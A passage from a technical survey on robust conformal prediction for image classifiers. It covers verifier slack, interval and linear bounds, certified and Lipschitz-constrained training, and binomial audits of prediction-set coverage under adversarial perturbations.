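A robust prediction set can include a wrong label that the ordinary set leaves out, either because the network gives that label a low enough score somewhere in the ball, or because it never does but the verifier's bound is too loose to prove it. The number of extra labels also depends on how many labels have scores just above the threshold. A better verifier can reduce only the slack, the distance between its bound and the exact value.

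### Telling the causes apart

In the running example, label A has an ordinary score of 0.690 and a lowest score in the ball of 0.599, so the network's real sensitivity accounts for a drop of 0.091. Linear bounds on the separate logits add 0.025 of slack, and interval bounds add 0.099. With the threshold at 0.55, A enters the set only under interval bounds, because of their slack. If the threshold were 0.60, A would enter even with an exact verifier.

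For a small network, a complete verifier can supply the exact score. For a larger one, an attack can narrow it down by searching the ball for the point where the label's score is lowest:

certified score ≤ exact lowest score ≤ score found by the attack ≤ ordinary score

The drop from the ordinary score to the attack's score is real sensitivity. The remaining drop to the certified score is slack in the bound, sensitivity that the attack missed, or both. In the example, a single gradient step moves the input to (1.1, 0.8), where the score is 0.599, the exact minimum.

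Counting the labels whose scores are at or below the threshold then shows how much each cause contributes. Suppose two labels for an image meet the threshold under the ordinary scores, three under the attacked scores and seven under the certified scores. A perfect verifier would return between three and seven labels, so slack in the bounds accounts for at most four of the five extra labels. For robust calibration, one would instead compare the thresholds computed from the ordinary, attacked and certified calibration scores.

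The smallest perturbation that an attack finds is often much larger than the radius a verifier can certify. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, found that for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation with which an attack changed the prediction was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius their verifiers could certify.

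### Crowded thresholds

A model's class probabilities add up to one, so at most 1/p labels can have a probability of p or more. With the score 1 − f(x)_y, a threshold of 0.90 admits at most 10 labels, a threshold of 0.95 at most 20, and a threshold of 0.98 at most 50. When the threshold is close to 1, adding a small margin can admit many more labels.

When a classifier is inaccurate and has many classes, even a small margin in robust calibration can make the prediction sets much larger, so large robust sets don't prove that the bounds are very loose. The TinyImageNet network of Jeary and colleagues ranked the correct label first for only 29.65% of test images, so it needed a high threshold to reach 90% coverage. Its ordinary sets averaged 38 of the 200 labels, which implies a threshold of roughly 1 − 1/38 = 0.974 or more. Robust calibration doubled the average set size, even though the margin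 must have been below about 0.026, since a larger one would have admitted every label.

### Coverage above the target

Suppose the bounds in robust calibration were exact and an attacker found the worst point in every ball. The true label's score would then be S_max(X, Y), and the threshold would be q_max. By the usual ranking argument, coverage would exceed the target by at most 1/(n + 1) if there were no ties. With n = 4,500 calibration images and a 90% target, coverage would be at most 90.02%.

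Jeary and colleagues measured coverage of 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 98.3% on CIFAR-100 and 96.5% on TinyImageNet under ℓ2 attacks. Either slack in the bounds had raised the thresholds too far, or the attacks had missed the worst points, or both.

If the verifier also computed worst-case scores for the test images, about 90% of the images would score at or below the threshold, by exchangeability. For those images, the true label provably stays in the set throughout the ball. On CIFAR-10, the attack removed the true label from 0.5% of the sets. The remaining 9.5% or so of the images are in doubt, because the attack failed on them but the verifier could not rule out a stronger attack.

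Robust inference may exceed the target coverage even with exact bounds. To remove the true label from the prediction set, an attacker has to find an input where every point in the surrounding ball gives that label a score above q. Projected gradient descent normally tries to raise the score only at the received input. The 98.6% coverage that robust inference reached on CIFAR-10 may therefore partly reflect an attack that did not target the whole ball.

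### How slack grows through a network

In linear bound propagation, all the slack comes from unstable ReLUs. If the input to a ReLU ranges from l to u, the upper line lies above the function by as much as

u·|l| / (u − l)

For the example range from −0.1 to 0.3, this error is 0.075, and doubling both limits doubles it. Each unstable neuron passes on its error, multiplied by the size of its outgoing weight, so a wide layer has more errors to add up. These errors widen the ranges in the next layer, which makes more neurons there unstable and increases the errors of those already unstable.

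Interval bounds lose precision in linear layers as well. In the earlier example with x1 and x2, two layers of sums and differences made the ranges twice too wide. After 20 such layers, they are 1,024 times too wide. Each analogous layer with n neurons and weights of equal size makes the ranges too wide by a further factor of √n, which is 32 for 1,024 neurons.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, likewise describe the error of interval bounds as growing exponentially with depth. Increasing width loosens the bounds less, at least in networks trained to have good interval bounds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports on such networks at half to 16 times the width of a standard architecture. As width increased, the bounds loosened only gradually, and certified accuracy on the training data kept rising, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

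### What interval analysis cannot prove

Some of this imprecision is unavoidable, whatever the weights. Consider the network

f(x) = 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x)

which equals 1 − |x|. It is positive at 0 and negative at −2 and 2, and it stays positive for every x between −1 and 1. For x in [−r, r], however, interval analysis lets both ReLUs reach r at once and gives a lower limit of 1 − 2r. It can prove that f is positive only for r below 0.5.

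A different network could do better, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no feed-forward ReLU network lets interval analysis verify these three points for every radius below 1. A network that classifies them correctly at all those radii must output zero at both −1 and 1. They show that when a network maps two inputs to the same output, the range computed for some interval strictly between those inputs contains that output. Interval analysis therefore cannot rule out zero on some interval between −1 and 1, although the network is positive there.

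The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Given at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust within a radius of α around every point. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough to make the proof impossible.

Mirman and colleagues present these results as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The general theorem gives this explanation only limited support, because it only rules out proofs for balls that come arbitrarily close to touching. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier proof that networks with precise interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. So at a fixed smaller radius, the difficulty is finding such a network.

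### The single-neuron barrier

Linear bounds cannot be made arbitrarily tight. For one unstable ReLU, the smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle, bounded below by the ReLU itself and above by CROWN's upper line. Salman and colleagues show that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN and Fast-Lin, can do no better than a linear program that uses this triangle for every neuron and computes the best possible bounds on the hidden neurons.

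Solving those linear programs took more than 22 years of processor time, but the results were only slightly better than those of an existing fast method. Most of the gap between certificates and attacks remained, so better slopes alone cannot remove most of the slack.

A verifier can get past the convex relaxation barrier by splitting neurons into cases or by relaxing several neurons together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduces a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time, and a fast version of it outperformed the best possible method within the original barrier.

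### Linear bounds over ℓ2 balls

Linear bounds are especially loose for ℓ2 perturbations. The dual-norm formula is exact for the first layer and for the final step back to the input, but the lines that bound each ReLU depend only on that neuron's own range. They therefore also have to hold for combinations of neuron values that no point in the ℓ2 ball produces.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, illustrate this with the function −relu(x1) − relu(x2) on the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around zero. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so the usual upper line is 0.5·x + 0.5, and

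−relu(x1) − relu(x2) ≥ −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 1

The constant −1 is needed at the corner (1, 1) of the surrounding box, but this corner lies outside the ball. Within the ball, −0.707 is enough, which raises the lower limit over the ball from −1.707 to −1.414, the exact minimum.

SDP-CROWN makes this correction systematically. It takes the slopes g from ordinary bound propagation and computes a new constant. For a weighted sum of ReLUs with weights c, over a ball of radius ρ around zero, the bound is

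c·relu(x) ≥ g·x − ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂

where the minimum applies to each coordinate separately. Ordinary bound propagation has the ℓ1 norm in place of the ℓ2 norm, which can make the constant up to √n times larger for n neurons. When the ball has a different centre, the constant depends on one extra parameter per layer. Every non-negative value of this parameter is sound, so the verifier can optimize it together with the slopes.

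The formula comes from semidefinite programming, a type of optimization that can represent how neurons vary together. The running time of full semidefinite verifiers grows with the cube of the number of neurons, and Chiu and colleagues consider them impractical above about 10,000 neurons. They tested SDP-CROWN on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

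| Method | Verified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% | 289 s |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Upper limit from an attack | 72.5% | – |

SDP-CROWN did not always verify the most images. On a small MNIST network at a radius of 1.0, it verified 32.5%, while β-CROWN verified 36% and a full semidefinite verifier 53%. Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, so SDP-CROWN's gains may differ on ordinary networks.

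Results for prediction sets show signs of the same weakness. On the CIFAR-10 network of Jeary and colleagues, ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.001 and ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.03 lowered the coverage of ordinary sets by similar amounts, to 87.2% and 87.8%. But robust calibration had 93.1% coverage under the ℓ∞ attack and 99.5% under the ℓ2 attack, and robust inference added about five times as many labels in the ℓ2 test as in the ℓ∞ test. The most likely explanation is loose ℓ2 bounds. A weak ℓ2 attack could also contribute, but the one they used took 100 steps, each about an eighth of the radius.

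Randomized smoothing usually gives its guarantees in ℓ2, so most comparisons between smoothing and verification use that norm. These comparisons test verifiers in the norm where linear bounds are weakest. Jeary and colleagues' experiments predate SDP-CROWN, and Massena and colleagues used CROWN.

### Training networks for tight bounds

One can train a network that is easier to verify instead of improving the verifier. In certified training with interval bounds, each step bounds the logits over the ball, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss computed with the true label's logit at its lower bound and the other logits at their upper bounds. Loose intervals increase this loss, so training favours weights whose contributions do not cancel and discourages unstable neurons, which switch between active and inactive within the ball. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons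 on MNIST by sampling points from each ball. At a radius of 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable neurons as a strong form of adversarial training, which trains on attacked images.

These restrictions reduce accuracy on clean images. The CTBENCH benchmark, published in 2025, retuned the main methods for ℓ∞ perturbations under equal conditions. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. MTL-IBP, one of the strongest methods, minimizes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on attacked images.

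| Data and radius | Standard training (clean only) | Interval training | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The drop is small on MNIST but large on CIFAR-10, where even MTL-IBP loses 12 percentage points at the smaller radius and 37 at the larger one.

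Adversarial training reduces accuracy less, but it did not make the networks verifiable. At a radius of 2/255, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 88.67% clean accuracy and classified 72.41% of the images correctly under attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images with 1,000 seconds for each. Jeary and colleagues expect adversarial training to tighten the bounds in VRCP. That may hold at their ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about eight times smaller.

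Certified training does not always produce tight interval bounds. Mao and colleagues found that, at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. They could still certify these networks because their verifier used branch and bound. An operator who computes prediction sets with interval bounds alone would therefore do better with pure interval training, despite its lower accuracy.

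### Why the loosest method often trains best

Jovanović and colleagues found that training with looser bounds can give higher certified accuracy. On MNIST with a radius of 0.3, training with interval bounds gave 86.8% certified accuracy, compared with 70.2% for CROWN and 69.8% for the relaxation used in Fast-Lin. On a normally trained network, interval bounds were by far the loosest of the three, and CROWN's were slightly tighter than Fast-Lin's.

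A perfect optimizer would provably never do worse with a strictly tighter relaxation, so when tighter relaxations give worse training results, the cause must be the optimization. With CROWN, a tiny change in the weights can flip the slope of a lower line between 0 and 1, which makes the training loss jump in a way the gradient doesn't reflect. Fast-Lin's relaxation has no such jumps, but its bounds depend on the weights in a more complicated way, so a gradient step is less reliable. Interval bounds avoid both problems. Attempts to improve one property of a tighter relaxation often made another worse.

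The pattern has exceptions. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, it certified more images than pure interval training on TinyImageNet (22.14% against 19.82%) and on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, but fewer on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius.

### Prediction sets on certifiably trained networks

Neither Jeary et al. nor Massena et al. report prediction sets for networks trained with interval bounds. Jeary et al. also excluded adversarial training because they assume the attack size is unknown at training time.

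Tighter bounds reduce the margin, but lower accuracy raises the threshold and enlarges the ordinary sets, so the effect on set size could go either way. On CIFAR-10 the trade-off looks favourable. The MTL-IBP network had a clean accuracy of 78.82%, slightly above the 76.52% of Jeary and colleagues' network, and a certified accuracy of 64.41% at a much larger ℓ∞ radius. The two networks have different architectures, and certifying the MTL-IBP network took a stronger verifier, so only an experiment could show whether its sets would be smaller.

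Such an experiment would have to use ℓ∞ perturbations. Mao and colleagues restricted their benchmark to that norm because they knew of no scalable, deterministic certified training method for other norms. However, Massena and colleagues trained Lipschitz-constrained networks on datasets as large as ImageNet, which is a counterexample for ℓ2.

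## Lipschitz-bounded networks as a cheaper source of bounds

Certified training makes a network easier for a verifier to bound. Building a network whose outputs provably cannot change quickly removes the need for a verifier. Massena and colleagues take this approach in lip-rcp, which relies on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs.

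### One margin for every input

Let L_net be a Lipschitz constant that holds for each of the network's logits, and L_score one for the score as a function of the label's logit. A perturbation of length at most ε moves a logit by at most L_net·ε, so it moves the score by at most

M = L_net·L_score·ε

The best-case score is therefore S(x, y) − M, and the worst-case score is S(x, y) + M. Computing both takes one forward pass through the network, plus a subtraction and an addition. For the sigmoid score, L_score is 1/(4T), because the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4 and dividing its input by the temperature T divides the slope by T.

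A verifier's bound holds only for the ball around one input, so each new input needs another run. A Lipschitz bound is global, so it has to allow for the most sensitive place in the input space. In the two-neuron network of the running example, each logit has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 2. At the input (1, 0.9), with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, this gives an upper limit of 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 for zA and a lower limit of 2.8 − 0.2 = 2.6 for zB, both of which are exact. At (−1, 0.5), both hidden neurons output zero throughout the ball, so the logits don't change. Even interval bound propagation can prove this, but the Lipschitz bound still allows each logit to move by 0.2.

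Massena and colleagues also give a tighter version that requires no extra computation, which shifts the logit before applying the sigmoid. The sigmoid score falls as the label's logit rises, so the ordinary prediction set contains every label whose logit is at least some cutoff c. The tighter version lowers this cutoff to c − L_net·ε. Suppose a network with L_net = 1 has a cutoff of 0.40, and three labels have logits of 0.52, 0.38 and 0.31. The ordinary set contains only the first label. With a radius of ε = 0.03, the cutoff falls to 0.37, and the set contains the first two labels.

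Shifting the score by M can be much cruder. With T = 0.1 and a bias of 0, M is 0.075, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.23 and puts all three labels in the set. This happens because M is based on the sigmoid's steepest slope, while the curve is nearly flat at these logits. In the tighter version, the temperature and bias don't affect the sets, because only the comparison between logits matters.

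### Why robust inference and robust calibration coincide

With a constant margin M, the two variants of VRCP become the same method. Robust calibration adds M to every calibration score. This leaves their order unchanged, so the score at rank k rises from q to q + M, and the set contains every label with

S(x̃, y) ≤ q + M

Robust inference keeps the threshold q and includes every label with S(x̃, y) − M ≤ q, which is the same condition.

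The argument requires worst-case scores at calibration time. Massena and colleagues refer to the lower scores instead, apparently by mistake. Calibrating on the lower scores would give a threshold of q − M and prediction sets smaller than the ordinary ones, with no protection against perturbations.

The equivalence also holds when the shift applies to the logit. Robust inference raises the test logit by L_net·ε and compares it with the cutoff c. Robust calibration lowers every calibration logit by L_net·ε, which lowers the cutoff to c − L_net·ε. The score itself changes by different amounts for different labels, but the two variants agree whenever the bounds shift by the same constant on some scale that preserves the order of the scores.

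The softmax score also has such a scale, the label's log-odds. Its corner bound shifts the log-odds by 2·L_net·ε/T for every input and label, so the variants still coincide.

Robust inference and robust calibration can give different prediction sets when the widths of the bounds vary between inputs or labels, as they do with a verifier's local bounds or with a separate Lipschitz constant for each label. Suppose label A's logit has a Lipschitz constant of 1, label B's has a constant of 2, and the radius is 0.1. With the sigmoid score, robust inference lowers the original logit cutoff c by 0.1 for A and by 0.2 for B. Robust calibration uses one cutoff for both labels, and if all the calibration examples near the threshold belong to class A, that cutoff falls by only 0.1. Label B with a logit of c − 0.15 is then included only under robust inference.

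A constant shift also makes it safe to switch radii in robust calibration, because the same calibration examples exceed the threshold at every radius. The operator can therefore choose a new radius for each input and recompute the threshold with one addition.

### Why ordinary networks have useless constants

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a sound constant for the whole network. The ℓ2 constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

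The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a tight bound only when the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. After ten such pairs, the product is about a million. At a radius of 0.03, the bound would let each logit move by more than 31,000, and every label would enter the set. Computing a network's exact constant instead is NP-hard.

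For an ordinary network, even the exact Lipschitz constant would be too large to give a useful bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of research on Lipschitz-bounded networks, includes an example of an ordinary ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 image. The top logit's lead over the runner-up falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so the difference between two logits must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 146. A global bound at a radius of 0.03 would have to allow for a change of 4.4 in that difference around every image, enough to multiply the odds between the two labels by about 80.

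### Layers that preserve length

Lipschitz networks avoid the first problem by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. A chain of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the layers' constants. A matrix that shrinks some directions would also keep the constant at or below 1, but the network might then vary much less than its bound allows. The two weight matrices in the running example are orthogonal matrices multiplied by √2, so the product of their constants, 2, is also the exact constant.

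One simple way to keep weights close to orthogonal during training is to penalize departures from orthogonality, but this does not strictly bound the Lipschitz constant. A stricter way is to compute the weights from unrestricted parameters. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so training can adjust θ freely. With most such methods, the final weights can be computed once and stored, so predictions take no longer than in an ordinary network. Massena and colleagues report that the constraints added 9.6% to the running time of their TinyImageNet model compared with an otherwise identical unconstrained one.

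The activation function also matters. A ReLU never increases distances, but it shortens vectors by zeroing their negative entries. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x), with weight vectors (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each vector has length √2, so the product bound is 2. If the weights are scaled to bring this bound down to 1, the network computes only |x|/2.

GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups of neurons, does not have this problem because sorting preserves a vector's length. For example, a GroupSort network can compute |x| exactly with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in every layer. The first layer turns x into the pair x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort puts the larger value first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Massena and colleagues use GroupSort with groups of two in their ImageNet network.

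### Training for wide gaps

A small Lipschitz constant produces small prediction sets only if the logits of the right and wrong labels are far enough apart. If they typically differ by 0.01, allowing for a shift of 0.03 will add many wrong labels to the set. An ordinary network can widen the gaps by increasing its weights, but a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant has to move its decision boundaries away from the training images.

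The training loss therefore has to reward wide gaps. Brau and colleagues describe a hinge loss for this purpose:

max(0, √2·L·ε − lead of the true label)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the logit vector, and a perturbation of length ε can change the difference between two logits by at most √2·L·ε. The loss reaches zero once the true label's logit exceeds the others by enough that no such perturbation can remove its lead. Massena and colleagues use a related loss that also rewards a large average difference between the network's outputs for different classes. They set its margin to 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 0.3 for TinyImageNet.

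### What one score costs

Massena and colleagues compare how the time to compute one score grows for each method. In the table, n is the number of noisy copies of the input used for smoothing, t_v is the verifier's running time, and t_b is the time to compute the bound in CAS, the smoothing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. A 1 means the time does not depend on n, t_v or t_b. RSCP is Gendler and colleagues' original smoothing method.

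| Method | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|
| RSCP | n | n |
| CAS | n | n × t_b |
| VRCP, robust inference | 1 | t_v |
| VRCP, robust calibration | t_v | 1 |
| lip-rcp | 1 | 1 |

Only lip-rcp avoids extra work at both stages, and its bounds can also be computed quickly enough to audit ordinary prediction sets. The table omits the computation needed to train a suitable network. It also slightly overstates the computation needed for robust inference, since one run of the verifier can usually cover all the labels.

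### Limits and recent progress

VRCP works with an existing network that its verifier can handle, whereas lip-rcp usually needs one trained for the purpose. Lip-rcp also excludes standard transformers, because ordinary attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

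Massena and colleagues state their coverage guarantee only for ℓ2 perturbations, but it also holds for ℓ1 perturbations up to the same radius, because the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball. Covering an ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image takes an ℓ2 radius about 55 times as large. That may be manageable for Jeary and colleagues' ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, but the common benchmark radius of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

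Limiting the Lipschitz constant also restricts which functions a network can represent. Some Lipschitz-bounded architectures can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has established this for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many labels.

Low accuracy has been the main weakness of Lipschitz-bounded networks, especially on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) improved it by scaling these networks to between one and two billion parameters. Training updates each weight matrix directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, and convolutions are replaced with one-pixel shifts of some channels, which preserve length. The largest network classified 57.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The earlier BRONet, with 86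 million parameters, reached 49.3% and 37.6%, or 52.3% and 40.7% when its training data included generated images.

Much of the improvement seems to come from size. With about 65 million parameters each, LipNeXt and BRONet had almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (81.5% and 81.6%), and LipNeXt certified only slightly more images (71.2% against 70.6%). Earlier Lipschitz networks soon stopped improving as they grew, so the gain from size is still significant. Hu and colleagues do not report prediction sets, but lip-rcp could use such a network directly because it needs only the Lipschitz constant.

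The guarantee also depends on computing that constant correctly. The power method, a common algorithm for computing the spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small. The margin M is then also too small, and the coverage proof fails. Brau and colleagues describe a formal analysis that found exploitable errors in the published code of GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method. They also warn that low-precision arithmetic during training, which LipNeXt uses, can affect whether the constant is valid.

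In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compared Lipschitz bounds with randomized smoothing on image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. They measured the share of pixels that each method could certify as correct under attack. On street scenes, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.17, smoothing an unconstrained network with 120 forward passes certified 84.8% of pixels, against 77.3% for a Lipschitz network, but took about 600 times as long. On pictures of pets, at a radius of 0.1, they applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network, and smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound. The two tests used different images, but they suggest that smoothing did better on the street scenes mainly because it could use a more accurate network, rather than because it gave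 tighter bounds.

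## Auditing ordinary prediction sets with verified bounds

Verified bounds can also measure how robust ordinary prediction sets are, without enlarging them. An operator who wants small sets may accept some loss of coverage under attack if the loss has a known limit. Massena and colleagues show how to obtain such a limit from verified bounds, whereas testing with attacks can't establish one.

### Two sets that enclose the ordinary one

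The audit uses clean, labelled examples, so the bounds apply to the ball around the clean input x. Robust inference, by contrast, searches the ball around the received input. With the ordinary threshold q, the bounds define two sets:

conservative set = { y : S_low(x, y) ≤ q }

restrictive set = { y : S_high(x, y) ≤ q }

The conservative set contains every label that some point of the ball might admit. The restrictive set contains only labels that provably stay in at every point. For any attacked input x̃ in the ball,

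S_low(x, y) ≤ S(x̃, y) ≤ S_high(x, y)

The ordinary set for the attacked input x̃ always contains the restrictive set and is contained in the conservative set. Any label in the restrictive set has a worst-case score of at most q, so its score at x̃ is also at most q and the ordinary set includes it. Any label in the ordinary set has a score of at most q at x̃, so its best-case score is also at most q and the conservative set includes it.

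In the two-neuron example, q is 0.55. With exact limits, A's best-case score is 0.599 and B's worst-case score is 0.401, so the restrictive and conservative sets are both {B}. No attack within the ball can therefore change the ordinary set. With interval bounds on the separate logits, both scores become 0.500. The restrictive set is still {B}, but the conservative set grows to {A, B} because A's best-case score is now below q.

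Since the sets enclose the ordinary one for each example, the same ordering holds for coverage:

coverage of restrictive sets ≤ coverage under attack ≤ coverage of conservative sets

All three are probabilities over a new test example, with the calibration data and the threshold held fixed. Massena and colleagues write the attack as a function of the input and the radius. The inequalities hold at every point in the ball, so they also apply when the attacker knows the true label.

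With exact bounds, the lower limit equals the worst-case coverage, because the strongest attacker moves each input to the point where the true label's score is highest. The upper limit is the coverage that robust inference would have on unattacked inputs. This upper limit is of little use for assessing security, because coverage under any actual attack already gives a tighter upper limit on the worst case.

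### From a count to a guarantee

The coverage of the restrictive sets is unknown, but the operator can estimate it from m fresh labelled examples. For each example, the verifier computes the worst-case score of the true label; the other labels' scores aren't needed. The example counts as a failure if the worst-case score exceeds q. The same run usually also gives the best-case score for the upper estimate.

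The observed share of failures may be lower than the true failure rate by chance. If the examples are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact upper confidence limit on the true rate. For k observed failures, the limit is the largest failure rate p for which the chance of k or fewer failures is at least δ. The true rate exceeds this limit with probability at most δ. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends this kind of limit as standard practice for reporting classification results.

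Suppose there are 20 evaluation images and one of them fails, and the operator wants 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of at most one failure is

(1 − p)^20 + 20·p·(1 − p)^19

This probability is 0.392 for p = 0.10, 0.069 for p = 0.20 and 0.024 for p = 0.25. It equals 0.05 at p = 0.216, so although the observed coverage is 95%, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that coverage under attack is at least 78.4%.

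Loose bounds leave this conclusion valid because they can only turn successes into failures, which lowers the limit. An operator may therefore mix verifiers in an audit, as in robust inference.

### Bounds for every radius at once

The calculation so far is valid for one radius chosen in advance. Massena and colleagues extend it to all radii simultaneously, so the operator doesn't have to guess how strong an attack will be.

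Infinitely many radii would seem to need infinitely many checks, but the coverage of the restrictive sets can only fall as the radius grows. Their proof picks the radii at which the true failure rate reaches 1/m, 2/m and so on up to (m − 1)/m. Nobody knows these radii, but they depend on the data distribution and not on the evaluation sample, so the binomial limit is valid at each of them. Between two neighbouring radii, the failure rate changes by at most 1/m. (The failure rate can also jump at a single radius, which takes some extra care in the proof.)

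That makes m − 1 checks for the lower limit and as many for the upper limit. If each may fail with probability δ/(2m − 2), the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the evaluation sample, the following then holds at every radius:

lower binomial limit − 1/m ≤ coverage under attack ≤ upper binomial limit + 1/m

The paper's main theorem omits the two 1/m terms, but its proof relies on two appendix theorems that include them, so the proof supports only the version with 1/m. The difference is negligible for large samples, as the table shows for the lower limit. The first row of the table is the example above, and the second uses the sample size and δ from Massena and colleagues' CIFAR-10 audit with an invented count of 500 failures.

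| Sample | Observed coverage | Limit for one radius | Limit for all radii, without 1/m | Limit for all radii, with 1/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 images, 1 failure, δ = 0.05 | 95% | 78.4% | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| 5,000 images, 500 failures, δ = 0.0001 | 90% | 88.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |

With 5,000 images, 1/m is 0.02 percentage points. Covering all radii instead of one loosens the bound by about one percentage point, even though each check may fail with probability at most one in a hundred million.

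The limits hold for all attacks as well as all radii, because the event with probability 1 − δ concerns the restrictive and conservative sets and involves no particular attack. They therefore hold even if the attacker has read the audit report. The theorem requires independent examples, whereas ordinary conformal prediction requires only exchangeable ones. It also assumes that the score is continuous in the input, as 1 − f(x)_y is for a ReLU network.

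A verifier has to run again for each plotted radius. Between two plotted radii, the limit at the larger one still holds. A Lipschitz bound gives the whole curve from one pass through the network. If the sets include labels with a logit of at least c, a true label with logit z_y provably stays in the set up to the radius (z_y − c)/L_net. In the earlier example, with a cutoff of 0.40 and a constant of 1, a true label with a logit of 0.52 stays in the set up to a radius of 0.12. Sorting these radii over the evaluation sample shows how many examples lack this guarantee at any given radius. Massena and colleagues therefore say that auditing with Lipschitz bounds is as efficient as ordinary conformal prediction.

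### Why the calibration data cannot be reused

An auditor could try to avoid needing a separate evaluation sample by counting failures on the calibration data. Gendler and colleagues proposed a bound of this kind in their Theorem 2. Suppose an attack can raise any score by at most M. Their bound τ is the highest coverage level whose threshold, computed from the same calibration scores, is at most q − M. In the nine-score example with M = 0.10, q − M is 0.45, the seventh-smallest score, so τ = 7/10 and the theorem would guarantee 70% coverage under attack.

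Massena and colleagues point out that this compares a fixed number with a random one. The coverage in the theorem is an average over all possible calibration sets, while the bound τ depends on the set the operator drew. Some draws can push τ above the coverage, which makes the stated inequality false. The proof fails where it applies a standard lemma about the ranking of scores, which holds only for a level chosen before seeing the scores. Gendler and colleagues themselves remark that τ is known only after looking at the data.

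A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the scores of true labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attack raises each of them by 0.3. With nine calibration scores and an 80% target, the threshold is 0.8 on average, so coverage under attack is 50%. But in 19.6% of calibration draws, τ is 60% or 70%. τ is therefore not a guarantee, although it isn't systematically too high here, since it averages only 43% over many draws.

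In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, the same error appears in the second part of Proposition 5.1, which generalizes the bound to margins that differ between examples. The rest of that proposition, which proves coverage for robust calibration with smoothed scores, does not depend on the faulty step. Neither does Gendler and colleagues' guarantee for their enlarged sets.

The published numbers are probably close to correct, because the fluctuations shrink as the calibration set grows. Gendler and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which should keep the error well below one percentage point. When they attacked ordinary conformal prediction with smoothed scores, they measured coverage of 86.78% on CIFAR-10, 87.10% on CIFAR-100 and 88.12% on ImageNet, and their average bounds were below these figures. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction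 Sets* uses the faulty bound in a plot to show that one smoothing method certifies higher coverage than another. That ranking is unlikely to change, since both methods have the same error.

Using a fresh sample removes the problem but requires more labelled data. Once calibration is finished, q is fixed, so each new example fails independently with the same probability.

### The CIFAR-10 audit

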